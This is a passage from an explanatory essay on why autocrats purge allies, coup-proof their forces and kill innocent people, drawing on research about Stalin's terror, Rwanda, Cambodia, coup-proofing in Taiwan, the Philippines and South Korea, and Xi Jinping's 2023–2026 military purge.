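If this explanation is right, the men rulers execute are often those whose friends can't do much about it. However, the numbers may exaggerate the pattern. Goldring and Matthews counted only punishments within three years of a person's leaving the ruling body. Grigory Zinoviev, a founding member of the Soviet leadership, lost his Politburo seat in 1926 and was shot in 1936, so he would not count as executed. Also, 160 of the 572 people came from the Politburo, and Stalin's victims probably account for many of the executions among later members. The higher rate of purges among founders is a more robust finding, since it held when Goldring and Matthews left out each ruling body in turn.

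### Loyal subordinates or able ones?

After a purge, the ruler has to fill the empty posts. Egorov and Sonin, in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), argue that insecure rulers prefer mediocre subordinates. An able security chief is better at judging how strong a plot against the ruler is. He can use this skill to defend the ruler, but also to decide when to change sides.

Suppose that outsiders plot against a ruler once every ten years on average. An able security chief stops 90 per cent of these plots and a mediocre one stops 70 per cent, so the ruler's yearly risk from outsiders is 1 per cent with the able chief and 3 per cent with the mediocre one. Suppose also that the mediocre chief never betrays him. If the able chief has a 1 per cent chance of doing so each year, the ruler's total risk with him is about 2 per cent, and the ruler is safer appointing him. But if the ruler looks weak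 and the chance of betrayal rises to 5 per cent, the total is about 6 per cent, and the ruler is safer with the mediocre chief.

This holds only if weakness encourages betrayal more than it encourages outsiders to plot. If outsiders also began plotting three times as often, the risk would be about 8 per cent with the able chief and 9 per cent with the mediocre one, so the able chief would again be the safer choice. A ruler with strong enemies abroad faces a similar problem, because officers he can trust may not be able to win a war. Stalin took that risk when he purged the Red Army a few years before Germany invaded.

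### Xi Jinping's generals

China's president, Xi Jinping, began an anti-corruption campaign in the armed forces in mid-2023, a few months after securing a third term. By July 2026 he had removed five members of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, including two vice-chairmen, according to The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China’s army* (2026). He had also removed a former defence minister and at least a dozen senior generals. It is China's largest military purge in half a century.

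The most surprising target was Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior general, whom observers had long considered Xi's closest ally in the military. Their fathers had been close friends. In January 2026 the authorities announced investigations into Zhang and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that China removed both men from the state commission on 28 August, which left two active members out of seven. The two are Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who used to run the military's anti-corruption body.

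On 21 September the party leadership expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the party, pending confirmation by the Central Committee, and sent their cases to military prosecutors. The official charges, reported in Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military for serious discipline* (2026), include forming "self-serving cliques", being disloyal and dishonest to the party, and taking huge bribes to help others win promotion. Ruberry's *Xi purges top generals for ‘disloyalty’* (2026) calls the charge of forming cliques and factions unprecedented.

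The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports disagreement over what the purge means. Tian Shichen, a former defence ministry official who runs a Chinese think tank, accepts the official explanation. He says removing corrupt officers strengthens the armed forces and rejects the idea that Xi is gathering personal power. The military's newspaper puts more weight on politics, accusing the two generals of undermining the party's absolute leadership over the army.

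James Char, a Singapore-based scholar of Chinese security, thinks the removal of Zhang's protégés has strengthened Xi. Other analysts see some insecurity. Xi is widely expected to begin a fourth term at the party congress in late 2027, and they think this has increased his need for security inside the regime.

The corruption and disloyalty charges may describe the same conduct. A general who sells promotions gains both money and officers who owe him their careers, and Goldring and Matthews consider such a following one of the things that make an ally dangerous. The charges could therefore be true without explaining the timing of the investigation. If paying for promotion was common in the armed forces, Xi could have investigated many officers, and he chose when to investigate Zhang.

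A ruler can be both strong and insecure, as in Sudduth's model. Eight months passed between the announcement of the investigation and the expulsions, and as far as outsiders can tell, no part of the army tried to protect Zhang. That is fairly good evidence that Xi could remove him safely, but much weaker evidence about whether Xi feared him. Nobody outside the leadership knows whether Zhang was planning anything.

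The purge deprived China's military of Zhang, its most senior officer with combat experience, which he gained in the 1979 war with Vietnam. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute thinks an upheaval on this scale has probably affected China's readiness for a full-scale war over Taiwan, although routine operations have continued. She thinks Xi accepts the disruption now for the sake of discipline and readiness later. If so, he doesn't see himself as trading ability for loyalty.

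In late September 2026, five of the commission's seven seats were still empty, and Char did not expect Xi to fill them before the 2027 congress. Dozens of second-line officers had moved into key posts lower down. Acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior roles, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). An acting commander has a strong incentive to please Xi and has had little time to build his own following.

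## Why do defences against rivals lead to violence against civilians?

A purge removes particular people, but their successors command the same troops. Many rulers therefore also practise coup-proofing, which means organising the army and police so that no group within them can seize power. *Coup-Proofing* (1999), James Quinlivan's study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, describes the main techniques. The ruler builds a second army alongside the regular one, strong enough to fight any unit that attempts a coup. He sets up several police and intelligence agencies with overlapping duties, so that they watch the army and one another. He gives the most sensitive posts to relatives or members of his tribe or sect, who would probably lose their positions if he lost power.

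Saddam Hussein's Iraq had a particularly large number of armed forces and security agencies. Besides the regular army, there were the Popular Army, the Republican Guard, the Special Republican Guard and a militia called Saddam's Fedayeen. Four security and intelligence agencies worked alongside them, and no authority below Saddam coordinated them.

Coup-proofing is a defence against soldiers and officials, but civilians seem to suffer from it too.

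### Police who don't know whom to arrest

Greitens argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016) that a ruler can't defend himself equally well against a coup and against the public. Finding out who is planning a protest takes a police force that pools its information and recruits from every part of society, but preventing a coup takes several forces that distrust one another, staffed by a narrow group the ruler can rely on. Greitens calls this the coercive dilemma. Rulers design their forces for the threat that worries them most when they take power, and they find it hard to change them later.

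A police force split into competing agencies and recruited from a narrow social group knows little about the public. Its agencies keep information from one another, and its officers have few friends or relatives in the places they police. If they can't tell which of fifty suspects is the conspirator, they may kill or jail all fifty, while a better-informed force could quietly arrest one person the night before a protest. The officers also have less reason to hold back, because their agencies try to outdo one another in arrests to win the ruler's favour, and because most people find it easier to torture strangers than neighbours.

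Greitens argues that the rulers who worry most about the public build police forces designed to find opponents early, and that these forces kill fewer people because their surveillance is so broad. Before this, researchers had mostly expected rulers to use more violence when the public became more threatening.

The main evidence comes from Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea, which were all anti-communist dictatorships that faced American pressure over human rights. Greitens used archives and more than 140 interviews to compare them in *Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism* (2013), the dissertation on which the book is based.

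Chiang Kai-shek brought a coup-proofed security system to Taiwan when he lost mainland China to the Communists in 1949. His two main intelligence agencies were bitter rivals, native Taiwanese had little part in either, and the state killed thousands of people in these years. Communist infiltration of his army had contributed to his defeat on the mainland, so Chiang wanted better information. His son Chiang Ching-kuo merged overlapping agencies, gave the two rivals separate work and in 1955 placed the whole system under a National Security Bureau. The government also drew more Taiwanese into its intelligence networks. Violence fell in the mid-1950s and stayed low, and the regime executed almost nobody in its last two decades.

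However, the reform was bloody. Much of the violence between 1949 and 1955 was directed at the regime's own soldiers and officials, as Chiang Ching-kuo hunted for spies and removed his father's rivals. Financial rewards made the violence worse. Under a 1950 rule, an informant received 30 per cent of a convicted spy's confiscated property, and another 35 per cent went to the people who had built the case. Agents invented cases, including one involving 130 people, and former officers later explained that the aim was to collect these rewards and impress superiors.

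In the Philippines, President Ferdinand Marcos was more afraid of powerful families and his own officers than of the public. After declaring martial law in 1972, he relied on four competing security agencies and filled key posts with relatives and fellow Ilocanos, people from his home region. His cousin Fabian Ver ran presidential security and put three of his own sons in command positions there. By 1985, a third of the armed forces' combat troops were guarding the president.

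In the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, the police who dealt with everyone but his rivals were short of staff and knew very little. In the 1980s the country had one internal security officer for every 1,120 people, compared with one for every 132 in Taiwan. In 1984 surveillance agents in Manila could use no more than five litres of petrol a day. One report from the mid-1970s advised agents to keep their distance from villagers, in case local women were spies. Agents who tried to infiltrate areas held by communist rebels gave themselves away by drinking with pro-government militiamen. With so few informants, the security forces got much of their information from interrogation and torture, and state violence rose steadily until Marcos fell in 1986.

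South Korea had both kinds of police at different times. Syngman Rhee, its first president, set agencies against one another and staffed them mainly with men who had served the Japanese colonial government, and violence was high. Park Chung Hee began with a more unified and more representative system under the Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA). After 1972, when he gave himself near-total power and became more afraid of a coup, he set the KCIA against two other agencies and relied on officers from his home region, Kyongsang. Violence rose, and much of it fell on the rival region of Cholla, which had almost nobody in the security services. His successor, Chun Doo Hwan, faced a major popular uprising in his first months. He put one agency in charge and used conscripts as riot police. This reduced the violence but eventually overstrained the system.

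Park and Chiang each ruled with both kinds of police, and the violence changed with the system, which makes their cases useful evidence about the role of character. Their personalities may have changed too, but for that to explain the violence, Chiang would have had to become gentler with age and Park harsher.

It is harder to show that dividing the police caused the violence. A ruler who fears a coup may both divide his police and order more killing, so the two could occur together even if the division had no effect on the killing. Taiwan's violence may have fallen partly because the regime had already killed or jailed most of the people it suspected. In the Philippines, a growing communist insurgency would probably have made any government more violent, though indiscriminate violence may also have helped the rebels recruit.

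China and North Korea don't fit Greitens's theory well. Their communist rulers built fairly unified security systems that drew in large numbers of ordinary people, yet they killed on a greater scale than the three anti-communist regimes. North Korea has one security officer for every 124 people, a slightly higher proportion than Taiwan had. A well-informed police force allows a ruler to repress selectively, but only if he wants to. Greitens accepts that revolutionary communist regimes may fall outside the theory.

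### Do the precautions prevent coups?

Coup-proofing does not seem to keep rulers reliably safe, so it may not make them less afraid. In Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), which covers security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, coup attempts were less likely to succeed where rulers had balanced the army with presidential guards, militarised police or militias. But the resentment this caused among regular soldiers could provoke new attempts, and with several armed forces involved, a coup could turn into a civil war.

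Marcos and Park both lost power after their own security officials turned on them. Marcos took his defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, out of the chain of command in 1978, and in 1981 he made Ver head of the armed forces instead of the other main candidate, Fidel Ramos. Enrile and Ramos each built up armed units of their own, and in February 1986 they led the mutiny that helped to end his rule. Park's security agencies were also real rivals, and in 1979 the head of the KCIA shot dead both Park and the chief of his bodyguard at a dinner.

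Coup-proofing, like a purge, is most dangerous for a ruler whose rivals are strong, because a general can attempt a coup before a new guard regiment is ready.

### Mass killing as a weapon against rivals

A ruler's rivals may be too strong to purge and too alert to coup-proof against. Van der Maat (2020) argues in *Genocidal Consolidation* that some rulers in this position have won by killing large numbers of civilians who had little to do with the dispute.

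The theory concerns mass killings of an outgroup, meaning an ethnic group, religious group or class outside the governing coalition, whose members are killed regardless of what they have done. Governments often carry out such killings in guerrilla wars, where they destroy villages to deprive rebels of food and recruits. But van der Maat found that this did not explain 12 of the 31 episodes since 1945, because either there was no guerrilla war or the killing spread far from the rebels into areas the government controlled. He estimates that these 12 episodes killed between eight and eleven million people.

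Killing civilians for who they are is puzzling because a government in secure control can arrest its opponents one by one. Such killing gives the rest of the group a reason to resist, since obedience won't save them, and it may bring in foreign armies. Purging generals is also dangerous, so a ruler who wanted to do both would seem better off purging the generals first.

Van der Maat argues that killing civilians helps the ruler deal with rival generals. The process starts with a commitment problem between the ruler and his rivals. The ruler, or a faction close to him, then raises militias outside his rivals' control. The militias recruit poor young men and reward them partly with loot and status. They are too weak to defeat trained soldiers, but they can terrorise unarmed people.

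Next, the militias attack the outgroup in public. Most people in the majority may be horrified, but helping the victims could get them killed, so they stay at home or join the crowd. Their inaction looks like support, which makes it harder for local police chiefs, governors and army officers to protect the victims. An official who does so reveals which side he is on and becomes a target himself, but he will probably survive if he does nothing.

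Suppose a rival general has ten district commanders behind him and needs at least six of them to fight. If the ruler attacked the general openly, all ten would expect to be next, and most would probably fight. If militias instead start killing a minority in their districts, each commander can save himself by doing nothing. Once five of them do nothing, the general is too weak to act. The ruler has also learned which commanders are prepared to oppose him, and he can now purge the general as a traitor.

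### Rwanda, 1994

In early 1994 the Hutu majority controlled Rwanda's government, but its leaders were split between reformists who were willing to open up the political system and hardliners around the president's circle who were not. Tutsi rebels, the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), had been fighting the government since 1990. In the months before the genocide there were political murders and mob attacks on officials, militias were arming, and senior officers openly took sides.

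On 6 April, unknown attackers shot down the plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana and the army's chief of staff. The hardliners controlled the Presidential Guard, and the reformists took charge of the army. For three days the two forces fought in and around Kigali, the capital, at times with artillery. At the same time, the hardliners and their militias, the Interahamwe, began killing Tutsi civilians.

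The militias mostly killed by day and announced it widely. They ordered Hutu they met on the way to Tutsi homes to join them, and they forced people who had hidden Tutsi to kill them or be killed as traitors. Many of these Hutu had Tutsi friends or relatives. Some helped Tutsi at night or when they were alone, but could not stop the killing once they were part of a mob.

Resistance was strongest where the reformists were, and some local officials there successfully organised people to fight the militias. But as the hardliners took neighbouring districts, their militias could cross into those still resisting. More and more officials resigned or gave in, and the militias killed or drove out most of the rest. Within two weeks the genocide had reached every region under government control. By then the hardliners had removed General Marcel Gatsinzi and the rest of the reformist military command,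 along with all the reformist prefects, who were in charge of regional security.

The militias went on to kill more than half a million Tutsi, almost two-thirds of those in the country, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Autocrats Kill*. The hardliners had defeated their Hutu rivals, but the killing did nothing to stop the RPF, which won the war and took control of the country after three and a half months. The Interahamwe fled instead of fighting, and the army put up little resistance because so many senior officers were in hiding.

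This sequence fits the theory closely, but it also fits a simpler one. Scott Straus, who studied the perpetrators, argued in 2006 that Hutu leaders turned to genocide in a desperate attempt to win the war. Van der Maat objects that much of the killing happened far from the rebels, where the government could have picked out individual enemies. This is a good reason to doubt that the killing made military sense, but frightened leaders may have believed it did. The president's death, the renewed war and the fight between Hutu factions all came within days of each other, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered most. The order in which districts fell and what happened to their officials are better evidence for van der Maat's argument.

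The killing in Cambodia lasted nearly four years. The communist Khmer Rouge won a civil war in 1975, and its regional factions then turned on one another. The leader, Pol Pot, relied on adolescent peasants from the south-west to impose the revolution in other regions. He demanded so much rice from the north-west, a rival's region, that people there starved. The most dangerous faction had trained in Vietnam and was based in the east. Early attempts to purge it failed, so mass killing reached the east last, and a purge of the eastern leaders followed. By 1979 Pol Pot had purged over half of the regime's most senior members, including the heads of five of its six zones. Vietnam then invaded and drove him from power.

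### Twelve mass killings

Two cases are weak evidence for a theory that may have been built from them, so Van der Maat also tested his theory on non-democratic countries between 1950 and 2004. He defined a mass killing as at least 10,000 civilian deaths in a year, and he used coups, failed coups and rumours of coups as signs of a struggle inside the regime. Mass killings outside guerrilla wars began after about 2 per cent of years with such signs, compared with 0.3 per cent of years without them. The link with mass killings in guerrilla wars was weaker and not statistically significant.

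Purges followed the same pattern. Van der Maat counted only the removal of people with armed supporters, such as army chiefs or heads of the secret police. Rulers did this in half of the years in which these mass killings were under way (22 of 44), compared with 13 per cent of other years and 11 per cent of the years with mass killing in guerrilla wars. The leaders responsible for the 12 episodes carried out such purges in only 3 of their 87 other years in power. If they had simply been violent men, we would expect them to have purged more often in those years too.

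The mass killings also seem to have protected the leaders who started them. These leaders were less likely to die violently or go to prison within five years than similar leaders who did not start one. They were also less likely to lose power to people inside the regime, although that result fell just short of statistical significance. But the comparison includes only ten leaders who managed to start a mass killing, and they may already have been stronger than their rivals.

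All these results depend on 12 episodes, three of which took place under Mao Zedong. One of the three is the Great Leap Forward, whose victims mostly starved. A leader can use hunger to punish a rival's region, as happened in Cambodia, but hunger does not force a police chief to choose sides the way a mob outside his office does. Only half of the 12 episodes followed a recorded coup, coup attempt or coup rumour, though van der Maat finds signs of serious rivalry in most of the others.

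The theory is also much better at explaining mass killings than at predicting them. No mass killing followed in 286 of the 292 years with signs of rivalry. The *Genocidal Consolidation Web Appendix* lists 19 rulers whose circumstances put them at high risk of starting a mass killing but who did not, including Nikita Khrushchev in 1955, Marcos in 1972 and Saddam Hussein in 1984.

### Myanmar and Xinjiang

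Later work applies the idea to rulers who were stronger than the Rwandan hardliners. In 2012 Myanmar's army began attacking the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine, and it eventually displaced more than 800,000 of them. The army called this counter-insurgency, but the Rohingya had no organised armed group until 2016, as van der Maat and Holmes (2021) point out in *The Puzzle of Genocidal Democratization*. They link the attacks to a generational change in the army that moved power from generals with supporters in the west of the country to generals with supporters in the east. In their account, the campaign tied down the western units and gave the new commander, Min Aung Hlaing, a chance to reorganise them under his own people.

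Van der Maat and van der Spijk (2025), in *Genocidal Personalization*, suggest something similar about China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. There was no serious insurgency, and the state already had enough surveillance to pick out individuals. They propose that Xi Jinping used the campaign to reorganise the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, and to build new security units outside the traditional chain of command. Some of these units are staffed by Muslims willing to repress their own people. Xi could in principle send them against rivals or protesters elsewhere in China, where Han Chinese troops might hesitate to fire on other Han.

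Xi may have gained a more loyal security force without planning the campaign for that purpose. The case would be stronger if he had used the new units against a rival, or if their creation had clearly weakened one. So far there is little direct evidence for the hypothesis.

### Is ideology indispensable?

Many scholars of genocide think explanations based on rivalry leave out the essential role of ideology. Benjamin Valentino argued in 2004 that, outside guerrilla wars, leaders commit mass killings because they see certain groups as a threat to the society they want to build. Jonathan Leader Maynard and Straus argue that ideology shapes which groups leaders find threatening and which responses they will consider. In a 2015 comparison of African countries, Straus found that governments facing similar violent challenges responded differently depending on what their countries' founders had said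 about whom the nation belonged to.

Van der Maat replies that ideology is too flexible to explain much by itself. Pol Pot could have taken rice from any region without departing from communism, but he chose a rival's. Explanations based on ideology also risk being circular, because observers often judge how radical a leader was by how many people he killed. Ideology also explains the timing of violence poorly. A fanatic who cared about his own survival would secure his position before carrying out his plans, while one who didn't care would kill whether or not he had rivals, and would presumably lose power more often. Myanmar's earlier generals held similar views of the Rohingya but did not start a campaign on this scale.

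These are strong arguments against ideology as a complete explanation, but they don't show that rulers can do without it. In 98 per cent of the years with signs of rivalry, no mass killing of this kind followed, so something besides rivalry must distinguish the rulers who kill from those who don't. Van der Maat accepts that ideology might limit the options leaders consider or direct the men who do the killing. He claims only that the mechanism could work without it, because a ruler can invent an outgroup if he has to.

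Ivory Coast is a problem for simple versions of both views. Its politicians fought over power from the 1990s onwards, and some claimed that many northerners were not real Ivorians. The country had a civil war, but no mass killing on the Rwandan scale. *Elite Rivalry, Mass Killing and Genocide in Authoritarian Regimes* (Van der Maat, 2024) treats it as a case with both rivalry and ideology but no mass killing. Straus's *Retreating From The Brink In Côte D’Ivoire* examines why the country pulled back. His broader theory gives weight to its first president, Félix Houphouët-Boigny, who had presented the country as a home for many peoples and dialogue as the way to settle disputes, a tradition that a faction calling for extermination would have found hard to overcome.

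The two explanations are therefore easier to combine than the dispute suggests. Rivalry helps explain why a regime starts killing when it does. Ideology may determine whether its leaders consider mass killing at all, and whether enough people go along with it that a local police chief thinks resisting is hopeless.

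## Why would a calculating ruler punish people who are innocent?

A ruler who wants to arrest only his enemies has to know who they are, but repression makes people hide their views from him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described this problem in a chapter called *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), using the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing. Greek cities began sending him every prize they had for it, and their delegates begged him to sing after dinner and applauded so wildly that he decided only the Greeks really listened to music.

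*Stalin and Our Times* (Harrison 2005) applies the dilemma to the Soviet Union. A ruler who misses a real plot may lose his life, while one who sees a plot where there is none kills other people, so a cautious ruler will prefer the second mistake. Stalin's deputy Vyacheslav Molotov later defended the terror in much the same way. He said it had removed people who might waver in a war, and "so what if one or two extra heads were chopped off".

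### When does the dilemma arise?

Wintrobe thought that a dictator has more to fear as his power grows. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) argues that this doesn't follow, because a repressive state can also crush a revolt more cheaply, with security forces already on the payroll.

In the model, the ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both see the same public sign, such as a cheering crowd. A popular ruler always gets cheers, and an unpopular one gets them more often the more repressive his regime is. The ruler then decides whether to pay to send out his forces, which always keeps him in power. If he doesn't, the opposition can challenge him, and it wins if he is unpopular.

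Suppose everyone initially thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the ruler is popular, and the opposition will challenge him if it thinks the chance that he is unpopular is above 30 per cent.

In a mild regime, an unpopular ruler might get cheers only 10 per cent of the time. When a ruler does get cheers, the chance that he is popular rises to 87 per cent, so nobody challenges him and he has no dilemma.

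In a harsher regime, where even a hostile crowd would cheer half the time, cheers raise the chance that the crowd is loyal only to 57 per cent. That leaves a 43 per cent chance that the opposition will act. If sending out his forces would lose the ruler half of what power is worth to him, he does slightly better by trusting the crowd. Ceaușescu trusted a crowd in Bucharest in 1989 and lost power. Tens of thousands of people had cheered him in the same square in 1968.

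In a very harsh regime, an unpopular ruler gets cheers 90 per cent of the time, so he learns almost nothing from them. But he now loses little by using his forces, so he sends them out every time, often against an opposition that couldn't have won.

Managed elections can ease the dilemma. In the middle case, the ruler can raise his chance of surviving from 57 to 82 per cent by holding an election that he always wins if he is popular and sometimes steals if he is not, as long as he steals it rarely enough that the opposition still takes a victory as a sign of popularity. The published version, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), adds that managing information in this way can let a ruler be more repressive. In an earlier version, Gehlbach and Luo (2022) went further and argued that the dilemma disappears if the ruler can adjust punishments to produce any amount of self-censorship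 he likes.

These results assume that the ruler knows how often frightened people cheer for a man they hate, which Nero apparently didn't. Even a ruler who is sure he has enemies still has to find out who they are.

### How many innocent people?

If enemies are rare, even fairly accurate police will mostly arrest innocent people. Suppose 50 people in a town of 1,000 are enemies of the regime and the police judge each person correctly 80 per cent of the time. They flag 40 of the 50 enemies, but also 190 of the 950 people who are not enemies, so only about 17 per cent of the 230 people they flag are enemies. If the police were right 99 per cent of the time, about 84 per cent of the people they flagged would be enemies.

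A ruler who understood this would still gain by punishing the people on the list if leaving an enemy free would hurt him more than about six times as much as losing an ordinary citizen. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011), in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, argue that a rational dictator with poor information will therefore kill and imprison people knowing that many of them are not enemies.

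*Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin 2006), an earlier version, contains the mathematics. A revolt succeeds if enemies make up more than a certain share of the population, *θ*. The ruler loses something, such as a worker, with each person he removes, so he removes just enough people to bring their share down to *θ*. If enemies are initially a share *α* of the population and a share *v* of the people the police flag, he has to remove (*α* − *θ*)/(*v* − *θ*) of the population.

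Suppose that a revolt in the town would succeed if more than 3 per cent of people were enemies. With police who are right 99 per cent of the time, the ruler has to remove about 25 people, of whom 4 are innocent. At 80 per cent accuracy, he has to remove about 139, of whom 115 are innocent. The innocent deaths don't help him, and they slightly raise the share of enemies among the survivors. He accepts them because his police can't remove enough enemies without also removing innocent people.

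The model also predicts that a more secure ruler will kill fewer people because he can tolerate more enemies. With a threshold of 4 per cent instead of 3, he would remove about 75 people at 80 per cent accuracy.

Stalin seems to have accepted far worse odds than these. Speaking of the Communist Party, he reportedly said that the goal was achieved even if only 5 per cent of those killed were truly enemies. That would make sense only if missing an enemy harmed him at least twenty times as much as losing a citizen. Weber, Castaneda Dower and Markevich estimate in *The Value of a Statistical Life in a Dictatorship* that he valued a citizen's life at about $43,000, roughly 6 per cent of the figure for the United States in the 1940s. But they infer this from regional differences in the terror by assuming that he traded lives for security, so their estimate can't be used to show that he did.

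### Stalin's three campaigns

Gregory and colleagues compare the model with three campaigns against ordinary Soviet citizens.

In 1930 Stalin ordered the police to execute or send to camps 60,000 of the most dangerous kulaks, or better-off peasants. The police took 65,000, shot 18,000 of them, and deported many more families. Kulaks were fairly easy to identify by their land and livestock. The leadership refused requests for higher limits, and officials checked tax records when peasants said they had been wrongly classed.

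The "mass operations" of 1937–38, part of the Great Terror, had much vaguer targets, including "anti-Soviet elements". The first limits allowed for 269,000 victims, but the police eventually sentenced about 767,000 people and shot half of them. Relatives sent the prosecutor's office 50,000 to 60,000 complaints a month, to little effect.

The "national operations" began in the same period and targeted minorities such as Poles and Germans. The police shot about 247,000 people and imprisoned 97,000. The centre set no limits on these operations. Gregory and colleagues explain this by the quality of the police's information, since internal passports recorded nationality.

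The model's main prediction holds up, because the campaign with the vaguest targets seems to have killed the most innocent people. But Gregory and colleagues judge that Stalin was more secure in 1937 than in 1930, which by itself should have meant fewer victims. They argue that his greater security was outweighed because he saw more enemies in 1937 and was less able to recognise them. Nobody has measured any of these three quantities independently, and with only three campaigns to explain, some combination of them would fit almost any result. Sonin (2008) says in *The dictator’s approach to electoral patterns* that the facts are consistent with the model but don't prove it.

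The arrest figures fit the model less well. The police executed or imprisoned about a third of the people they arrested in 1930 and 85 per cent in 1937. Gregory and colleagues treat the rise as a sign of worse information, as their model predicts. However, the version of the model they use for this assumes that the police arrest people at random and then decide who is an enemy. If enemies are a minority and the police are more likely than not to judge each person correctly, they cannot convict more than half of those they arrest. The 85 per cent rate suggests that the police chose their victims before arresting them, or that they hardly distinguished enemies from innocent people at all.

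The national operations are also a doubtful example of the police having good information. A passport could show that a man was Polish, but not that he was disloyal, so the police count as accurate in the model only if everyone in the group is assumed to be an enemy. The police sometimes got even nationality wrong. In the Perm region, they arrested 4,142 people in the operation against Germans, of whom only 390 were German.

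### Terror as labour discipline

Lskavyan (2007) offers a different reason for punishing the innocent in *A Rational Choice Explanation for Stalin's “Great Terror”*. Stalin ran the country as one enormous firm in which pay was a weak incentive, and he could not see which officials were shirking, although their colleagues could.

In Lskavyan's model, a ruler has two officials. If one reports the other for shirking, the ruler knows whom to punish. If neither does, he sometimes punishes one of them at random. An official who keeps quiet about a lazy colleague therefore risks being punished in his place, so he reports the colleague. Since both officials know this, neither shirks. The ruler still has to punish at random, or the threat would be empty, and everyone he punishes is innocent.

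Harrison suggests that a ruler may also sometimes act unpredictably to keep officials from manipulating him. If they can predict how he will react, they can steer him by choosing what to tell him.

However, random punishment can weaken the incentive to work. Kalyagin and Kozlov point out in *Coordination in Political Machinery under Dictatorship* that a threat works only to the extent that shirkers are more likely to be punished than everyone else. If shirkers have a 30 per cent chance of punishment and diligent officials 5 per cent, hard work cuts an official's risk by 25 percentage points. If a terror campaign raises those chances to 60 and 50 per cent, hard work cuts the risk by only 10 points.

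The number of victims is also hard to explain as discipline. Miller and Smith (2015), in *In the shadow of the Gulag*, accept that the threat of the labour camps made people work harder for lower wages. But a fully credible threat should leave almost no shirkers to imprison. They attribute the enormous scale of random imprisonment to Stalin's insecurity in a system with no legitimate process for succession. Discipline also doesn't easily explain why the police told the families of people they had shot that their relatives were in prison. Hiding executions makes them less effective at frightening the public, although an official would certainly have noticed that his colleague was gone.

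Lskavyan's account is more plausible for ministries and factories, where colleagues could watch each other, than for peasants or Poles. It also depends on the ruler sparing people who are reported to be working well, but in 1937 a good report gave little protection.

### What the secret police told Stalin

The police also had reasons to invent enemies, which the killing-of-innocents model leaves out because it treats their mistakes as honest. Factory managers usually lobbied for lower production targets, but police offices asked for higher limits on arrests and executions. Kalyagin and Kozlov attribute this difference to how easily a ruler can compare results. Factories differ in their equipment and supplies, so low output may not be the manager's fault. Police offices all had the same job and their victims were easy to count, so the office with the fewest looked lazy or disloyal. Western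 Siberia began with a limit of 5,000 executions, but by October 1938 its police had secured death sentences for almost 14,000 people. Some officers also chose victims for their large apartments.

Confessions did little to help the police tell enemies from innocent people. A confession is evidence of guilt only if guilty people are more likely to confess than innocent ones. If torture makes nearly everyone confess, a suspect who had a 17 per cent chance of being an enemy still has about a 17 per cent chance after confessing. According to an article on History News Network, nearly everyone the police executed in 1937–38 was innocent of the charges, and the police also shot the few who refused to confess.

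Torture also produced new suspects. One man in Novosibirsk named five fellow conspirators and two witnesses. If each conspirator had named five more, the next round would have had 25 suspects and the one after that 125. People who name friends and acquaintances to stop the pain choose more or less at random, so only about 5 per cent of those they named in the imaginary town would be enemies.

That is a serious problem for the model, because killing at random doesn't reduce the share of enemies. Even if the police in the town were right 60 per cent of the time, the ruler could kill all 410 people they flagged and still have too many enemies among the survivors. Poor information can lead a rational ruler to kill more innocent people, but if it is poor enough, the killing is useless to him.

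Harrison (2016), in *Fact and Fantasy in Soviet Records*, rejects some historians' view that Stalin was a weak dictator whose officials deceived him with false plots and pushed him into mass murder. Investigators could invent things, but only things that confirmed what Stalin already believed, such as that enemies at home worked with enemies abroad. He kept the security agencies small and divided, and he never let them analyse policy. When an officer mutinied in 1934, Stalin wrote during the investigation that the man was of course not alone and must be a Polish-German or Japanese agent, so any investigator who read this knew what he was supposed to find.

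Harrison concludes that historians can use secret-police records much like other documents, if they allow for the leader's beliefs at the time. The records are therefore much better evidence of what Stalin wanted to hear than of whether a particular plot existed.

If Harrison is right, Stalin was partly responsible for his own poor information. He also believed that experienced conspirators leave no documents, so a lack of evidence could never clear anyone. His successors still thought enemies surrounded the country, but they required independent facts before an arrest. They held much the same office and faced the same dilemma, which suggests the position alone did not force a ruler to accept such weak evidence.

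### Can terror create enemies?

Gregory and colleagues acknowledge that the model treats the number of enemies as fixed. In the imaginary town, the ruler removes 139 people, 115 of them innocent, and is left with 26 enemies among 861 survivors, which is just low enough. But if one relative or friend turns against him for every ten innocent people killed, enemies make up more than 4 per cent of the town and he has to start again.

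Something like this may have happened to the kulaks. In 1930 the police recorded 13,754 mass demonstrations in the countryside, with about 2.5 million participants. The arrests and deportations were only part of the cause, because the state was also seizing farms. Many deportees survived, angrier than before, and "former kulaks" were among the main targets of the mass operations seven years later.

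Stalin seems to have understood that repression could create enemies. During the campaign against the kulaks, officials checked soldiers' mail and tried to spare their families, so as not to anger the army. Fear may also have kept more people from resisting than grief drove to resist. Gregory and colleagues found no record of a serious threat to Stalin's life or of his associates trying to organise a coup. The terror may have prevented such threats, or there may never have been much of a conspiracy to stop.

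## What explains the killing in Stalin's Great Terror?

By 1936 Joseph Stalin had defeated every rival for the Soviet leadership, yet over the next two years his police shot about 700,000 people. Ducoulombier (2009), in *La Grande Terreur*, calls this the largest massacre any European state has carried out in peacetime. Historians mostly agree on what happened, but disagree about whether Stalin was in danger, wrongly thought he was, or saw that nobody could stop him.

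### From show trials to mass shootings

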